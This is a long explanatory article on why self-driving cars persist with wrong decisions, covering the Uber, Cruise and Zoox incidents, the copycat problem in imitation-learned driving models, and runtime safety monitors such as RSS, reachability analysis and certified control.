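The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath it. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again.

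Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision automatically. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Either response was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the industry's name for a stable stopped state, which may not actually minimize risk, for a car that cannot or should not go on.

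Two errors led to the pull-over. The software tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately, partly because the car's own body hid her from its lidar. As a result, it classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a stop in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was even after the wrong diagnosis. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Avoiding either error would presumably have kept the car stationary.

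The pull-over meets all three conditions for persistence. Moving was wrong from the start, because staying still would have avoided the danger, and the car's computers already held the evidence for that. More evidence arrived as the car drove. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion, but the car kept going.

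The car stopped only because its software detected that the left rear wheel's rotation had drifted too far out of step with that of the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car 5.8 seconds after the impact and took another three seconds to bring the car to rest. By then the car had reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the pull-over was already under way.

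Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated the subsystem that detects collisions and selects the response. It reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary after hitting the pedestrian. The update would not have prevented the car from hitting her, because it did not change how the car predicted her path or tracked her before the impact.

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the old subsystem could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman notes that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles. A single defect that seriously injures someone that often would be a significant risk in a large fleet.

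### Four ways to program persistence

Both programs lost information that should have changed the car's behaviour. Uber's rule discarded a pedestrian's past positions, while Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian and then continued without allowing for the possibility that she was nearby. Koopman recommends that designers find a way to account for people the software has stopped tracking. For example, a car could treat a missing pedestrian as still close to her last known position until its sensors show that the space is empty. However, trackers also drop false detections, and a car that kept allowing for all of them would often stop unnecessarily.

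Zoox had a related problem in 2025. On 8 May, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the original collision. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying at certain positions right beside it, and then drive off. Zoox paused its driverless operations and updated the software on the affected vehicles, up to 270 in total, by 21 May.

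The Zoox and Cruise cars both moved off when their software was not currently tracking a person right next to them. A stationary car can usually wait and check, since it needs no distance to stop and the main drawback of waiting is that it blocks the road for longer.

Waiting for more measurements before reacting is a sensible way to avoid false alarms. If one scan in a hundred contains a false obstacle and the errors are independent, two scans in a row will both contain one only once in ten thousand times. But the errors often aren't independent, because a reflection that produces a false obstacle in one scan may well do so in the next. Waiting then removes fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, and the car keeps getting closer to any real obstacle.

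Needless braking is dangerous too. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but the figures make Uber's concern understandable. The problem was that Uber chose a fixed one-second delay, which applied even when the car had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. Koopman sees Cruise's half-second delay as part of the same trade-off between false alarms and fast reactions, although the published reports do not establish that Cruise chose it for that reason.

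Even a correct prediction can be a poor reason to speed up. Suppose a car calculates a 99 percent chance that a pedestrian will leave its lane in time. If it accelerates, it usually saves a second or two, but one time in a hundred it will be going faster and be closer to her when it has to stop. The Cruise car also acted as if the danger had passed once the pedestrian in the 2023 crash had left its lane, although she was standing in traffic a few feet away.

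Koopman thinks the Cruise car may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. This may not have been the only such case. After two reports of crashes, NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and it also found two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. However, this mechanism was only partly programmed, since the prediction came from a trained model.

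Both companies' software planned a manoeuvre based on a false assumption. Uber's software planned to steer round the woman as if she were standing still, but it at least abandoned the plan 0.3 seconds later, when new measurements showed that it would not work. Cruise's software began a scripted pull-over on the assumption of a side impact, and nothing in the manoeuvre led it to reconsider. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who might be underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote staff to look.

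Waiting would leave more cars blocking the road. San Francisco officials had repeatedly criticised Cruise for this, and Koopman suspects that the criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over immediately. But after a car hits someone, checking that the person isn't under the wheels matters more than avoiding a short traffic jam.

### Were other people to blame?

Other people made serious mistakes in both crashes. The NTSB found that the probable cause in Tempe was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks only as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The pedestrian had crossed at night in front of an approaching car, and a blood test found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. In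 San Francisco, the pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against her signal. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

These facts matter a great deal for deciding who was to blame, but much less for deciding whether the software was at fault. The operator in Tempe was there to correct the software's mistakes, so the operator's inattention explains why nobody corrected this one, but not why the software made it.

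Jaywalking was also foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators, who were trained to handle jaywalkers, reported occasionally encountering people crossing away from crosswalks. At the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs there prohibited crossing. Software for city streets has to deal with people who break the rules, and Uber's simulation suggests that its car had more than four seconds to respond.

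The objection is stronger for the first impact in San Francisco. One member of Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and few designers would have planned for that exact sequence. Exponent estimated that a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than a second after that to stop. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

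Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, treating the car as a highly capable robot that can rely on its predictions when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, but comparing it with a human when it fails to stop in time. The car only needed to slow down after a person had been standing in traffic, or after the Nissan hit her. That did not require predicting where the Nissan would throw her, which would be unreasonable to expect of the software. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have braked on seeing that collision, and lists the car's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane as a contributing factor.

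The objection does not apply to the dragging because, as Koopman points out, the Nissan's driver had no part in starting the pull-over. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

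## Persistence learned from data: driving models that copy their own last action

Programmers wrote the rules that kept the Uber and Cruise cars going, but a trained model can learn to persist without such a rule. Drivers usually do what they were doing a moment ago, and a model trained on recordings of them can learn to rely on that pattern. It then repeats its own last action even when the road ahead has changed. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Researchers also call it the inertia problem, especially when it keeps a stationary car from setting off.

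### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a model on examples of an expert's behaviour. For driving, each example pairs the sensor data from one moment with what the driver did with the steering wheel and pedals. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all recorded moments, of

(model's action − driver's action)²

Nobody has to define good driving, and every car with sensors and a human driver can produce more examples.

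A single camera image doesn't show how fast a vehicle ahead is moving, so developers often give the model a short history of earlier images as well. This sometimes helps, but Wen, Lin and colleagues note in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) that for over 15 years researchers had been reporting models that drove worse with a history than with only the latest image.

But the history also reveals the driver's previous action. Two successive images show how far the car has moved, and so roughly whether the driver was braking or accelerating. That action is a very good predictor of the next one. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 hours of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, and found that the steering and pedal commands were almost identical to the previous ones in 69 percent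 of cases.

### A red light and a pedestrian

Suppose a recording covers 30 seconds at a red light, sampled ten times a second. The driver holds the brake for 299 frames and presses the accelerator in the last one, when the light turns green. A model that repeats the driver's previous action is right on 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7 percent. In a real car, the same model never moves off, because the previous action is now its own. Once it has braked, it keeps braking, even after the light turns green.

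Suppose another model uses the traffic light but misreads it in 2 percent of frames. It makes about six errors on the recording, so training selects the copier, even though only the other model can get through the junction. Wen and colleagues (2021) give the general condition. If copying fails only at moments of change, which make up a fraction *ε* of the recording, and the best driver that training could produce has an error of *E* on the same recording, training selects copying whenever *E* > *ε*. Here *ε* is 1/300. The argument isn't conclusive, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, because some other model might drive well and also fit the recording better than the copier. But it explains why collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because *ε* stays just as small.

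The opposite error, driving on when the car should brake, is more dangerous. Suppose a human driver cruises for a minute, then brakes for two seconds because a pedestrian steps out. At ten frames per second, the recording has 620 frames, and a model that copies the last action gets only the first frame of braking wrong. After that frame, the recorded history shows the car slowing down, so the model predicts more braking and appears to react just a tenth of a second late. When the model drives the car itself, no human starts the braking, so it keeps going and hits the pedestrian.

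A trained model is unlikely to rely only on copying its last action. It will usually combine that action with what the cameras show, and Chuang and colleagues describe the typical result as braking late or not at all.

### Why recordings hide the fault

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording of a human driver. The next image is always the one that the human's action produced, regardless of what the model outputs. In a closed-loop test, the model's action moves a simulated car, and the next input depends on where that car ends up. When a model that copies its last action makes a mistake in this test, the mistake becomes part of its history and leads to the next one.

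Wen and colleagues found in 2021 that models given a history predicted the expert's actions better than models without one on recordings they had not trained on, yet drove worse. Memorising the training data, the usual explanation when a model scores well but drives badly, doesn't explain this result, because it would also make the model do badly on new recordings. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) likewise warns that low error on recorded actions doesn't establish that a model can drive.

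Some newer benchmarks still allow this shortcut. NAVSIM takes a real scene, asks the model for a single four-second plan and simulates what would happen if the car followed it. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a planner that had no view of current traffic. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, along with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. It scored 91.1 out of 100, against 93.7 for the same planner with cameras. In the scenes the paper examined where the planner without cameras stopped for a crosswalk or red light, the car had usually begun braking before the test started, so the planner only had to continue braking.

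On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with longer routes that begin from a standstill, the planner completed 9.5 percent of routes without cameras and 30.5 percent with them. This shows that a high NAVSIM score can't rule out copying, though it doesn't show that leading models copy.

### Removing the shortcut, 2020 to 2022

The early experiments used small models that drove poorly by today's standards, but they showed that driving models do copy their own last action and that training can reduce this.

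In 2020, Wen and colleagues trained models to imitate experts controlling six simulated robots, such as a two-legged walker. They hid the robots' speeds so that a model needed past observations. To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the model's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. One walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some of the other robots never started moving.

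Their remedy trains two networks with opposing objectives. The first compresses recent observations into a summary, from which the model chooses its action. The second, an adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from that summary, and the first is rewarded for making this difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to choose the next one, because the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the first network is rewarded for removing only information that the two actions don't share. The walker's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The method brought no significant improvement when the robots worked from camera images, and the experiments did not include driving.

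The 2021 method is simpler and works with images. A small network first learns to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. When its prediction is wrong, something outside the car has probably changed, such as a traffic light, so the driving model's training gives those moments extra weight. In effect, this raises *ε*. The table shows the percentage of 100 test drives in dense CARLA traffic that each model completed.

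| Model | Car's own speed supplied | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| With history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| With history, extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When the model was given the car's speed, adding history lowered performance by almost ten percentage points, and putting extra weight on the moments of change only recovered that loss. History was much more useful when the model had no other source of speed, and in that case the reweighting gave a real improvement. In one test, the ordinary model with history drove into a slow car, while the reweighted model braked. However, too much weight on the moments of change made a model worse at ordinary driving, and it sometimes failed to stay in its lane.

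Speed can also become a shortcut, even when the model receives no history. According to *MOON* (2026), Codevilla and colleagues found that a driving model given its own speed can learn that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a similar effect in a drone controller, which relied on the measured velocity instead when its developers withheld the last command.

In 2022, Chuang and colleagues designed a network with two parts. The first receives the history and learns to predict only the change from the previous action to the next one. Copying the previous action doesn't help with this, because that action alone doesn't show when the driver will do something different. The second part combines what the first has learned with the latest image and chooses the action. With speed withheld, this design raised the number of successful drives in dense traffic from 34.1 to 52.0,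 compared with 41.9 for the 2021 method.

They also tested for copying directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the model had chosen to keep going, and replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary model chose to stop in 41 percent of these cases, although the current image was unchanged. The 2021 method reduced this to 23 percent and the new design to 16 percent. Some of these stops may be responses to the strange input, but the large differences between the models suggest that much of the effect was copying.

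In many of its failures, the ordinary model stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. A car that does this blocks the road, which is occasionally dangerous, but it is less likely to kill someone than a car that never brakes.

These remedies have not solved the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls these shortcuts an ongoing hazard of imitation learning. It notes that each case has needed either its own fix or a costly general remedy, in which an expert labels the situations the model gets into. It adds that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

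### Trading stuck cars for collisions

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop test from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They kept the first second of each recording but changed the destination, so a car that had gone straight might now need to turn left, and continuing the recorded movement was often wrong. The new destinations turned 3,888 scenes into 9,096.

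The study compared a planner trained by imitation with one also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The second planner received rewards for making progress and arriving, and penalties mainly for collisions and leaving the road. The table shows the percentage of drives that ended in each way.

| Training | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
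|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement only | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Both | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

The combination almost eliminated stuck cars, but increases in collisions and in cars leaving the road offset more than half of that gain. When Zhou and colleagues made the penalties for colliding and leaving the road five times as large, fewer cars left the road, but collisions rose from 23.0 to 27.3 percent.

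The test is only a rough measure of copying. "Stuck" covers every car that didn't arrive, collide or leave the road. The imitation planner had also learned to predict movement without knowing the destination, so the testers had to pick whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the destination. Some of its failures therefore happened because none of the six paths was suitable. The result is still a useful warning against measuring progress on the copycat problem by counting cars that fail to move.

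### Planners that keep to their plans on purpose

While some researchers were training models to ignore their last action, others were building planners, such as Song and colleagues' MomAD, that use their last plan to avoid wavering.

A planner can stick to its plan without repeating its last action. For example, a plan to stop at a red light stays the same while the car goes from cruising to braking to standing still. But when something happens that the plan didn't allow for, such as a child running into the road, sticking to the old plan and repeating the last action both favour driving on.

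Recent results suggest that reusing old plans indiscriminately makes driving less safe. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory in the same planner. With no memory, 0.92 percent of the planner's plans led to a predicted collision, averaged over horizons of one to six seconds. Blending in old plans without selection raised this to 1.01 percent, and using them selectively reduced it to 0.76 percent. The selective version uses an old plan only if it served the same navigation command (left, right or straight on), and gives it less influence if it differs greatly from the new candidate trajectories.

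This approach handles a change of route better than a sudden hazard. When a child steps into the road, the navigation command stays the same, so the old plan loses influence only if the planner's new candidate plans brake sharply enough. If they brake too gently, the planner still treats the old plan as relevant.

Some evidence also suggests that a planner can become safer while becoming less consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, expanded training reduced the agreement between successive plans, while the planner's collision-avoidance score rose by 4.7 points and its time-to-collision score by 4.1. The training changed many things at once, so this doesn't show that the lower consistency made the planner safer.

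None of these studies measured whether consistency makes a planner slower to react. Researchers could test this by running the same planner with and without its memory in a closed-loop simulation, making a hazard appear halfway through a drive, and timing how long each version takes to brake. Average collision rates can't show this, because sudden hazards are rare in ordinary recordings. A memory that prevents many small errors could lower the average and still delay braking by half a second in an emergency, in which time a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres.

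### How current models react to sudden hazards

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at a point the recorded car would reach in half a second to two seconds, and compared each model's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original. Only the inserted object and its shadow differed, so any change in the plan was a response to them.

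The six current models tested reacted weakly to pedestrians. For four of them, making a pedestrian visible raised the share of safe plans by at most about two percentage points. One model, AutoVLA, changed its plan by less than 5 centimetres on average in 35 percent of scenes with a crossing pedestrian. The best result came from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, and 62 percent of those plans were still unsafe. At 40 km/h, the top speed in the test, a pedestrian two seconds away is 22 metres ahead and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 8 metres, so lack of time doesn't explain the unsafe plans.

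Copying may not be the cause of this apparent persistence. Three of the six models received only the current front-camera image, so they had no earlier images to copy from, although a model can still rely too heavily on its current speed. The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before planning. With a pedestrian in the way, they usually wrote that the car should slow or stop, but then produced a trajectory that didn't slow enough.

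A simpler explanation is that the models' training data contained very little emergency braking. Theodoridis and colleagues took one of the models, ReCogDrive, and briefly retrained only the part that produces trajectories, using edited scenes with suitable braking added. Making the hazard visible raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 percentage points after retraining, compared with 0.5 before, and the model's score on ordinary driving barely changed. The retrained model also braked for animals, which were not in the new training data. Retraining also raised the share of safe plans from 6.8 to 54.2 percent in a test that used unedited images of real stationary vehicles and changed only the car's reported speed to create a hazard.

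This resembles the copycat problem in that the moments that matter most are rare in the recordings. Further training on ordinary driving can make things worse. Over ReCogDrive's three original training stages, its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the safety gain from seeing a stationary car at low speed fell from 10.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A change in the part that produces trajectories may account for some of the fall.

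The test scores a single plan from each model, so it can't show whether a model would brake half a second later or never.

### Has copying caused a crash on the road?

Researchers have clearly demonstrated copying in simulated robots and in CARLA, including in simulated crashes, but none of the studies described here traces a crash on a public road to copying. The Uber and Cruise crashes don't count as examples, because investigators could explain them largely by rules in the software.

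This is weak evidence that copying is harmless on the road. Production models may well receive enough history to copy from, since Elluswamy's estimate for Tesla's network assumed 30 seconds of video. After a crash, it would be hard to tell whether a model had copied its last action or failed to recognise the obstacle, because the car would have driven on in both cases. An investigator would need the model and the sensor data from the last few seconds, and could then rerun the model with the history altered, as Chuang and colleagues did. If the model braked for the same obstacle once the earlier images no longer showed that the car had been cruising, copying would be the likely cause.

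## Checking the planned path against physics and traffic rules

A trajectory that leads into a pedestrian is wrong whether the software misread a label, followed a bad rule or copied its own last action. A monitor can therefore test every trajectory before the car follows it, without working out why the software chose it. This suits trained models, whose errors are hard to trace, and software that changes often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calculates that it would take about 30 billion miles of test driving to show that a car has less than one fatal accident per billion hours. Developers would have to repeat the test driving whenever they changed the planner, whereas a check on the planner's output can stay the same.

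### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules for such a check, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They can't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. If it is surrounded by traffic on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it, it can't escape, and it could avoid that risk only by staying parked.

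RSS turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

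or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v*: the car's speed
- *u*: the speed of the vehicle ahead
- *ρ*: the response time, after which the car must be braking
- *a*: the hardest the car might accelerate during the response time
- *b*: the least braking the car then applies
- *B*: the hardest the vehicle ahead might brake

The first three terms add up to the farthest the car could travel before stopping, and the last is the shortest distance in which the vehicle ahead could stop.

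Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s follows a truck travelling at 15 m/s. The car takes up to half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 7 m/s² or more. The truck can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the half second, the car covers 10 metres at its current speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 31.5 metres to stop. The truck could stop in 14.1 metres, so the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 31.5 − 14.1, or about 27.7 metres.

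If both vehicles were travelling at 20 metres per second, the safe gap would be nearly 17 metres. Time to collision would give no warning in that case, because it is infinite for two vehicles at the same speed, however close they are.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time. After that, it must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

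The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. A car that starts with a safe gap either always keeps one or at some point gets too close. The formula allows for the slowest permitted reaction and the hardest braking by the car ahead, so the required response then avoids a collision. It leaves the car either with a safe gap or at a standstill, and the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for straight-line driving using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion.

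The calculation also takes little computing power. The monitor can work out the required response to each nearby vehicle separately and then apply the strictest one, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

### Paths that the tyres can't follow

A trajectory can keep a safe distance from everything and still be impossible to drive. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a monitor for a self-driving racing car. Besides checking for collisions, the monitor has to check that the trajectory starts at the car's actual position, stays within the car's turning and acceleration limits, obeys the rules of the road or race, and needs no more grip than the tyres have.

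The check on grip has to combine braking and cornering, because both use the same tyres. The total acceleration is

√(*a*² + (*v*²/*r*)²)

where *a* is the braking or acceleration along the path, *v* is the speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. Suppose a car swerves round an obstacle at 15 metres per second on a curve with a 40-metre radius while braking at 6 m/s². The curve alone requires 5.6 m/s², and a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75 allows about 7.4. The car could brake or swerve, but doing both requires 8.2 m/s², so it would slide.

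### Every place another road user could be

Reachability analysis is more general than RSS, which needs separate formulas for different kinds of encounter. It calculates every position another road user could reach at each future moment, given limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and tests whether the car's path stays clear of all those positions. Suppose a van is moving at 10 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². After one second, its front bumper could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of its lane. After two seconds, that stretch is about 20 metres long, and the van might also have changed lanes.

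These regions soon cover much of the road, so a monitor that required a completely clear path for the next five seconds would reject many reasonable plans. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, require only that the car always has a way out. Their monitor repeats these steps for each new plan:

1. Calculate every region that other road users could legally reach.
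2. Find the last moment on the planned trajectory at which the car could still escape all of those regions.
3. Plan a fail-safe trajectory from that moment, by braking if that is enough and otherwise by swerving, which keeps the car safe indefinitely, for example by stopping it.
4. If this works, let the car follow the new plan. If it doesn't, keep the previous plan, including its fail-safe trajectory.

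The car starts at a standstill and only replaces one verified plan with another, so it always has a verified way to stay safe. The monitor intervenes as late as it safely can, so a wrong decision goes undetected until following it any further would leave the car with no safe alternative.

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW. To show that it works with any planner, they wrote a deliberately bad one that picked speeds at random and weaved from side to side. In one drive, this planner accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle and never reacted to it. After seven seconds, the car began following the monitor's fail-safe trajectory, and it stopped directly in front of the dummy. This drive is a nearly pure example of a planner persisting with a wrong decision, and the monitor overrode it without any information about how the planner had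 chosen its path.

In other drives, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement was also simulated. It avoided a collision every time, although the scenes were much simpler than city traffic. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) used scenes recorded in real urban traffic and a planner that had no information about other road users. The car again followed only safe trajectories.

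A monitor that rejects too many good plans would be useless, so Pek and Althoff also measured how often theirs would intervene in ordinary driving. They recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic, and later ran the check on the driver's inputs as if a planner had produced them. In the drive with the most interventions, the monitor rejected 101 of 6,157 plans.

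About half of the rejections were justified. The driver was following too closely in 26 cases, the car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain in 18, and a pedestrian suddenly entered the road in three. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33, the monitor didn't account for right-of-way rules, so it allowed for an oncoming car turning across the BMW's path even though that car had to give way. In 14, a fail-safe trajectory existed but the optimisation software didn't find it. The last seven involved one vehicle that turned into a parking area outside the map, after which the monitor's predictions allowed that vehicle to drive anywhere.

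The monitor ran more than four checks a second, so the false alarms add up to roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 percent. Most of the false alarms had causes engineers could fix. However, the monitor wasn't controlling the car, so the test couldn't show how drivers behind would have coped with the extra braking.

Researchers have built similar checks into other planners. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a manoeuvre to also supply a fail-safe trajectory. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions made by a large language model.

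### A small car with one second to look ahead

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a simpler check on one-tenth-scale racing cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). Twenty times a second, their monitor calculated everywhere the car could be during the next second if it kept its current steering and throttle. If that region touched a wall, a cone or the predicted region of another car, a collision-avoiding controller took over. They tried the check with three controllers, including a neural network that had learned to steer on a track without obstacles.

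The monitor has 25 milliseconds for each calculation on the car's small computer. It represents the region the car could reach as a set of boxes that are always slightly too large. If its model of the car is right, the boxes cover every position the car might reach, but the monitor may raise a false alarm when only the excess part of a box touches an obstacle. If time is left, it repeats the calculation in steps half as long, which makes the boxes fit more closely. Musau and colleagues report that they kept missed deadlines to a minimum, so a small computer can run a check like this during driving.

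The method would be harder to use at road speeds. The model cars drove at no more than 1.5 metres per second and could stop within the one second that the monitor predicted. A full-sized car braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph needs nearly three seconds to stop, so the monitor would have to predict further ahead, and the excess area in the boxes grows with time. The monitor also assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction, which is much safer to assume for one second than for three.

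### Making the driving software supply evidence

These monitors usually get their list of obstacles from the driving software. If the software has discarded a fallen branch as noise, the branch won't be on that list, so the monitor can't detect that the planned path runs into it.

Giving the monitor its own perception system creates a different problem. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, sets three goals for a monitor. It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough to prove correct; honest, meaning it intervenes only when there is a danger; and sound, meaning it prevents collisions in a wide range of normal conditions. The paper argues that a conventional monitor can't meet all three, because the sophisticated perception it needs to tell snow from a motorcycle makes it too complex to verify.

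Their solution, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. For each action it proposes, the driving software must supply a certificate containing sensor measurements that show the action is safe. Each sensor signs its measurements cryptographically, so the software can choose which ones to include but can't alter or invent them. A small monitor then checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate.

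Lidar works well for this because each measured point shows that nothing blocked the laser's path to it. If enough points lie beyond the car's stopping distance and they cover the whole lane without large gaps, there can't be a large obstacle in between. Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The software left out the points that came from confetti, and the remaining points were dense enough for the monitor to accept.

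The researchers then made the software's snow filter too aggressive, so it also removed points from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, so the monitor rejected the certificate. Certified control can therefore catch a bad filter without information about how the filter works. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificate.

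The size of the permitted gaps determines how small an obstacle the monitor can rule out. One setting would rule out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but only those wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance the monitor would detect a car but could miss a motorcycle. It could also miss a thin horizontal barrier that falls between the lidar's rows, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape.

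The lidar certificate also shows only that the lane is empty now. The woman in Tempe entered the Uber car's lane so late that, if the certificate had covered only that lane, its failure would have left barely enough time for full braking. To protect someone who is about to enter the lane, the certificate would also have to include evidence about movement, and Chow and colleagues suggest adding rules such as those in RSS.

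Camera evidence is harder to check. To check lane markings, the monitor tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors that openpilot took up to a few seconds to correct. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or hidden by other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a production car but possible to improve.

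They also tested a more dangerous error, in which sunlight on a concrete barrier looks like a lane marking. They imitated it by raising one strip of tape above the floor so that it looked like a plausible lane line in the camera image. A certificate that combined the image with lidar points failed the monitor's check because the strip wasn't on the ground. However, the monitor had to rely on the driving software's estimate of where the ground was.

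### Traffic laws as formulas

A path can be free of obstacles and still go through a red light. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, built a system that checks planned trajectories against Chinese traffic laws and changes those that come too close to breaking one. The laws are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as speed and distance may change over time. Part of the red-light rule becomes:

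*Always, if the light is red, the car is less than 2 metres from the stop line or junction, and it isn't turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds.*

REDriver scores each planned trajectory by how far it is from breaking the law. For example, if the speed limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85, the score is 5. A negative score means a violation. When the score falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point in the trajectory responsible for the low score and changes the quantity that would raise the score most. In one example, a car would have crossed the stop line just as the light turned red, so REDriver took the car's planned position for two seconds before that moment and moved it back by 7.7 metres.

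Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulation with Apollo, an open-source driving system, at junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light law. The table shows in how many of 100 runs the car obeyed that law.

| Junction | Apollo alone | With REDriver, best threshold | With REDriver, most cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
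| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

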